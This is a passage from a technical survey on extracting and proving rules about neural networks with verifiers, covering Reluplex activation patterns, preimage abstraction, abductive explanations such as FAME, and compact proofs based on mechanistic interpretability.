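Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a search around Reluplex. Their rules depend on which ReLU units are on (have an output above zero). The search starts from one input that the network assigns to the desired class and records whether each unit is on or off. It then drops the conditions on the last hidden layer and uses Reluplex to check whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the class. It repeats this for each earlier layer until a proof fails, then restores that layer's conditions and tries to drop them one unit at a time. For six layers of 50 units each, this takes at most 56 calls to Reluplex.

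In their small example, the two units of the first hidden layer have net inputs x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The search finds that the class is 1 whenever the first unit is on and the second is off, which means

if x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the class is 1

This region is a wedge. A linear program can fit a box inside it, such as −0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ −0.6, which gives a rule of the kind Thrun extracted.

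Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. They proved 3,600 rules in about a minute each. In one of their boxes, the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, its bearing is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, the aircraft's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86, the intruder's relative heading is −2.83 and its speed is 300. Aviation experts confirmed that this property was valid and previously unknown. But the box fixes two of the five inputs at single values, so it has zero volume in the input space. Gopinath and colleagues also computed boxes from patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours, and they do not state whether this box came from a proven pattern.

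They concede that rules about inputs often have "tiny support", meaning that few inputs satisfy them, while conditions on a single hidden layer cover more inputs. To find these conditions, they ran the network on 384,221 inputs and trained decision trees to predict the class from the on-off states of one layer's units. One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of the inputs, or 28%, but they could prove only a stricter version of it with Reluplex, and that version may match fewer inputs. The conditions also refer to hidden units, which brings back the problem that made Thrun leave hidden units out of the rules.

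The extracted patterns also helped verification. To prove that A implies B, one can prove that A implies a certain hidden pattern and that the pattern implies B, so that each proof involves only part of the network. For one ACAS Xu property, this reduced the time from 31 minutes to 7. Another property, with essentially the same conditions as the collision-avoidance example in the first section, took about five hours to prove directly. With the patterns, a first stage took six minutes, and the longest of the remaining jobs took an hour and a half. But those jobs ran in parallel, so the total computation may not have fallen by as much.

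### Rules from preimages

A search can also start from the output. Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, approximated preimages to find out what makes a controller act as it does. This is a form of *specification mining*, the search for properties that an existing system satisfies.

Their network had two hidden layers and balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its four inputs were the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. For each action, the program worked backward through the layers and computed a region containing every state in which the network takes that action. A solver checked at each layer that the simplified region left nothing out.

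Each region took less than five minutes to compute and is the union of two half-spaces, so it can be described by two linear inequalities joined by "or". Outside the region for "left", the network must push right, which is a proved rule with only two conditions. A controller based on the extracted regions achieved the same perfect score as the network. This is probably the best evidence for the link between the two fields, since the rules are proved, short and good enough to replace the network. But the problem has only four inputs, and in a separate test with two inputs, the running time grew exponentially with layer width, which was at most 20 units.

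### Explaining a single decision

Much of the recent work starts from one input and tries to explain why the network gave it the class it did. An *abductive explanation* is a set of input features whose values guarantee the class, however the other features vary within an allowed range. It is therefore also a rule about a box of inputs, which has zero width along the features in the explanation and the full allowed width along the rest.

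*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how an ordinary verification query can check whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the class, and how repeated queries can shrink the set. The usual search starts with all features fixed, then frees them one at a time, calling the verifier after each. If the class is still certain, the feature stays free, and otherwise the search fixes it again. This resembles Thrun's growing box, except that each side has only two possible widths.

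Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, allow widths in between. In their example, a student's score is the larger of two numbers, the project mark and

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework

All marks range from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student gets 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee a B, because the weighted sum cannot exceed 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5. The algorithm then widens the two intervals in steps of 0.2 as long as the B remains certain. The resulting rule, which covers many more students, is that if the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is between 7 and 8.8, the grade is B.

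This is nearly the same as Thrun's specific-to-general search, but Izza and colleagues tested it with a logic solver on random forests, not neural networks. The search took 7.11 seconds on average across 38 datasets. Decision trees compare each input with a finite list of thresholds, so the search has finitely many intervals to try. A neural network has no such list, and each small step of the search would require solving another verification problem.

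Images have so many features that even one verifier call per feature takes a long time. A program cannot simply free all the features that pass on their own, though. Suppose that the class is certain as long as

1.5 − x₁ − x₂ − 0.2x₃ > 0

and that the input is (0, 0, 0), with each feature allowed to rise to 1. Any one feature can vary safely, but x₁ and x₂ together can lower the expression to −0.5.

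*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with linear bound propagation, which bounds the whole network with a formula like the one above. The formula gives the most that each feature can subtract from the margin. Here x₁ and x₂ can each subtract 1 and x₃ can subtract 0.2, so a margin of 1.5 is enough to free x₃ together with either x₁ or x₂. The program frees as many features as the margin allows, recomputes the bounds and repeats.

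The bounds are not exact, so FAME may keep some pixels that do not matter. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore pass FAME's result to VeriX+, an earlier method that uses the exact verifier Marabou. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+ alone: pixels kept / time | FAME, then VeriX+: pixels kept / time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 s | 224 / 13.7 s |
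| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 s | 114 / 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 s | 333 / 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 s | 322 / 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but its explanations for the fully connected traffic sign network were larger. For the convolutional traffic sign network, FAME reduced the explanation to 322 pixels in about 7 seconds. The exact method then ran for another 130 seconds without removing any more pixels.

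### The search can be harder than the proof

These explanations are minimal because no single feature can be left out, but a different set of features might be smaller. To find the smallest explanation, a program has to decide whether there is a small set of features that, once fixed, gives the same class for every setting of the others. A verifier can only check whether a given set meets this condition. For general networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so under standard complexity assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if each verifier call were instantaneous.

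In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied whether the search is easier for networks that add up the scores of small subnetworks, each with only a few inputs. If every subnetwork receives just one input, the number of verifier calls grows only linearly. They prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again when subnetworks can receive several inputs, even if the number of inputs per subnetwork has a fixed limit.

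One remedy is to use the worst value of a shared input for each subnetwork separately. Suppose two subnetworks both receive x₂. Their scores are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1, so the true total is always 1. Taking the worst score for each subnetwork gives a total of −4, and the program rejects a sufficient explanation. Validity interval analysis fails on network B for a similar reason.

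The other remedy avoids this loss by merging subnetworks that share inputs, which works if the merged groups stay small. Refaeli and colleagues tested it on nine datasets, using α,β-CROWN for the bounds and an integer programming solver for the search. On every dataset, its explanations were smaller on average than those of both one-feature-at-a-time searches. For German credit data, they contained 31.3% of the features, compared with 66.3% and 54.8%, and took 216 seconds instead of 3,064 and 1,620. Craven's objection to special architectures also applies here, since these explanations don't explain an ordinary network trained on the same data.

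### What a proved rule can leave out

A rule that has been proved correct can still be hard to read. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed explanations for a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units. On three handwritten digits, the standard kind of explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took four hours per image. De Palma and colleagues call one such explanation "too large to be meaningful". The verifier had run out of time on every one of these pixels, so it had not shown that any of them mattered.

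Their alternative separates pixels for which the verifier finds a counterexample from those it cannot settle. It lets the unsettled pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The explanations were still about as large, at 457 pixels, but the program found counterexamples for 207 of those pixels and took 74 minutes instead of four hours. The 207 pixels are more informative because changing them, together with the pixels already free to vary, can change the answer.

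An explanation can also be too small to be very informative. On breast cancer data, the explanations that Refaeli and colleagues computed contained 1.6% of the features on average, or less than one feature per case, so many of them must have been empty. An empty explanation means no permitted change to the input can alter the class. That may be reassuring, but a doctor still wouldn't know why the network chose that class. Permitting larger changes would bring features back into the explanation.

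Some proved rules are narrow because they have to hold for inputs that never occur. A box of loan applicants aged 18 to 25 with up to 40 years of employment includes an 18-year-old who has worked for 40 years. If the network rejects only such impossible applicants, the rule that it accepts everyone in the box is false, and the search has to shrink the box. A linear constraint that limits years of employment to age minus 15 would exclude these applicants, and validity interval analysis could use it. But nobody knows how to write constraints that separate pictures of digits from all other combinations of 784 pixel values.

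An extracted rule can also describe the network accurately when the network itself is wrong. For example, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network had misclassified as a 2 and extracted a box of similar images with the same error. A verification property normally comes from someone who knows what the network should do, but an extracted rule describes only what it does, so a person still has to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

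Unproven rules can be more useful than proven ones for some purposes, as Trepan's short trees suggested in the 1990s. Gopinath and colleagues used hidden-layer patterns as shortcuts in a larger digit classifier. When an image matched a pattern, the program returned the associated class without running the remaining layers. They kept patterns that were at least 98% accurate on validation images, without proving them. This cut running time by 22% and lowered the network's accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.03%.

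Even a complete set of true rules about a network's inputs and outputs would not describe its internal mechanism. For example, the same rules hold for networks A and B, although their hidden layers differ.

### How understanding the mechanism shortens a proof

Knowing the mechanism can also help with the proof, as the equations h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = h₄ would for network B. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using networks whose mechanism they had to discover. *Mechanistic interpretability* means trying to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

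They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention layer, which determines how much each number contributes to the output. The transformers learned a simple algorithm: attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in a number's size, and the network copies the number that receives the most attention.

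Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy rather than a rule that holds for every input. The obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that attention and copying are separate steps, and checks combinations of only three numbers at a time. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends on size in a simple way.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
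|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The third reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

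"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" attributes much of the lost accuracy to small parts of the network with no apparent structure. If we don't know how the errors from these parts combine, the proof has to assume the worst. Ten independent errors of 0.1 in random directions typically add up to about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 1. In one of the short proofs, a cruder way of bounding one of these parts reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right. Interval methods also have to assume the worst when they don't track how errors combine.

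The result supports a link between proof and understanding, but only for very small networks with a task that people can describe in a sentence. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs about mechanisms to vision models. Its algorithms search for a small *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour, and use a verifier to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They can also prove that the agreement holds when the activations outside the circuit vary within a continuous range. The search again calls a verifier, but it looks for parts of the network instead of boxes of inputs. The proof shows which parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but a person still has to work out what those parts compute.

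### Training until the extracted formula is correct

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) makes extraction and verification part of training. Hara and Watanabe trained small circuits with up to 12 hidden logistic units on 14 tasks about family trees and graphs, such as deciding whether one vertex can reach another within six edges. A circuit counts as a success only if the program can extract a logical formula from it and prove the formula equivalent to the intended rule.

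To extract a formula, the program divides all possible inputs into cases and computes an interval for the circuit's output in each. In one circuit for "has a father", the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father in the family tree, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. A negative output means "false", so the formula is "some y is the father of x". Because the cases cover every input, the formula describes the circuit completely, for family trees of any size. Unlike Thrun's robot arm rules, it leaves no gaps, because the inputs are logical facts and have no slanted boundaries.

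The program succeeded in 74 of 100 training runs on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. Of the 44 failures, 18 had counterexamples. In the other 26, the program extracted a formula but could not compare it with the intended rule, so the logical comparison was a greater obstacle than the interval analysis.

The formulas also revealed errors that testing had missed. Two circuits for counting a vertex's outgoing edges made no mistakes on the validation or test data, but their formulas included an irrelevant requirement that at least one vertex in the graph not be red. The circuits give wrong answers when every vertex is red.

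A correct formula can be unreadable until it is simplified. The formula the program extracted for "is next to a red vertex" had 355,428 characters before logical simplification reduced it to a short condition. Other formulas show how a circuit works. One circuit for reachability within six edges combines two circuits from earlier tasks. It checks whether y is reachable from x within four edges, or whether some z is reachable from x within two edges and y is reachable from z within four. The intended rule combines the same steps in the opposite order.

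In a separate experiment with much smaller circuits, Hara and Watanabe fed the checker's counterexamples back into training. With an exact checker, this raised the number of correct programs out of ten from five to eight for reversing a graph's edges, and from two to five for making the edges run both ways. When the checker only tested the programs on eight fixed graphs, it accepted all ten programs for reversing edges, but two were wrong.

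The checker in these experiments already has the intended rule, so they do not solve the problem of finding unknown rules. Training finds a circuit that implements the rule, and extraction confirms that it does. Hara and Watanabe also designed the circuits to make extraction possible, so one cannot simply use the method to explain an existing network.

The proofs hold for the saved weights under exact real arithmetic. The extractor rounds its interval bounds outward, but Hara and Watanabe note that guaranteeing how the circuit runs in PyTorch, a neural network library, would need separate bounds on rounding errors, especially for outputs close to the threshold between true and false. The "has a father" circuit's output stays more than 8 away from that threshold, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to change its answer.
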